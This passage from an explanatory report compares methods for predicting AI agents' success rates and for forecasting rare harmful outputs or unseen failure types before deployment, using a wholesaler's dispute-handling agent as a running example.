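Both methods beat a simple average, and both do worst on entirely new benchmarks, the test that most resembles a new deployment. The item-response method works best when a developer combines a familiar model with a familiar scaffold. Before any testing, it estimated such an agent's ability about as accurately as results from ten randomly chosen tasks would. But it cannot forecast how an agent with an entirely new model or scaffold will perform, which is often what a buyer has to judge.

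AUC is also the wrong measure for a staffing plan, because a method can rank every dispute correctly and still overstate the overall success rate by 20 percentage points. ADeLe's calibration error, the typical difference between predicted and actual success rates, is more useful. It was about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unseen benchmarks. That is encouraging, but the models were old and few of the questions resembled agents' work.

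Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on new tasks. The paper gives GPT-4o an AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on unseen ones, so the 88% may be an AUC rather than the share of predictions that were correct.

Some published figures measure only how well a method fits data it has already used. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.937 for an item-response model, but on agents and tasks whose results the model had already used. Like RAND's R-squared of 0.90, this figure does not show how well the model would predict new cases. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a similar model to current agents on 250 security tasks. The estimated chance of success on a task of median difficulty is 77% for the strongest group, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 42% for the weakest. These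 estimates describe the test results and are not forecasts.

### Forecasting rare failures

An agent's most damaging failures may be too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if it usually produced a safe one. The highest probabilities rose in a regular pattern as the number of queries grew. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, after a logarithmic conversion, and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

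The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports good forecasts for 70% of a dataset based on the other 30%. This was an easy test because the dataset contained 309 requests in 25 wordings each and was split at random, so almost every request would have appeared in both parts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found that forecasts on toxic messages from real users were too low for all eleven models tested. It explains that forecasts tend to be too low when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked.

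A related method, the Good–Turing estimate, estimates the chance that the next trial will produce a type of failure testers have not yet seen. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of trials. If three types of failure each occurred once in the wholesaler's 400 test disputes, the chance that the next dispute produces a new type is about 3 in 400, or 0.75%.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turned this idea into an upper limit that stays valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the limit is low enough. The paper also extends the method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from deployment, provided the developer knows how the two differ. But if the wholesaler's test contained no handwritten delivery notes, the 0.75% does not cover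 mistakes the agent might make in reading them.
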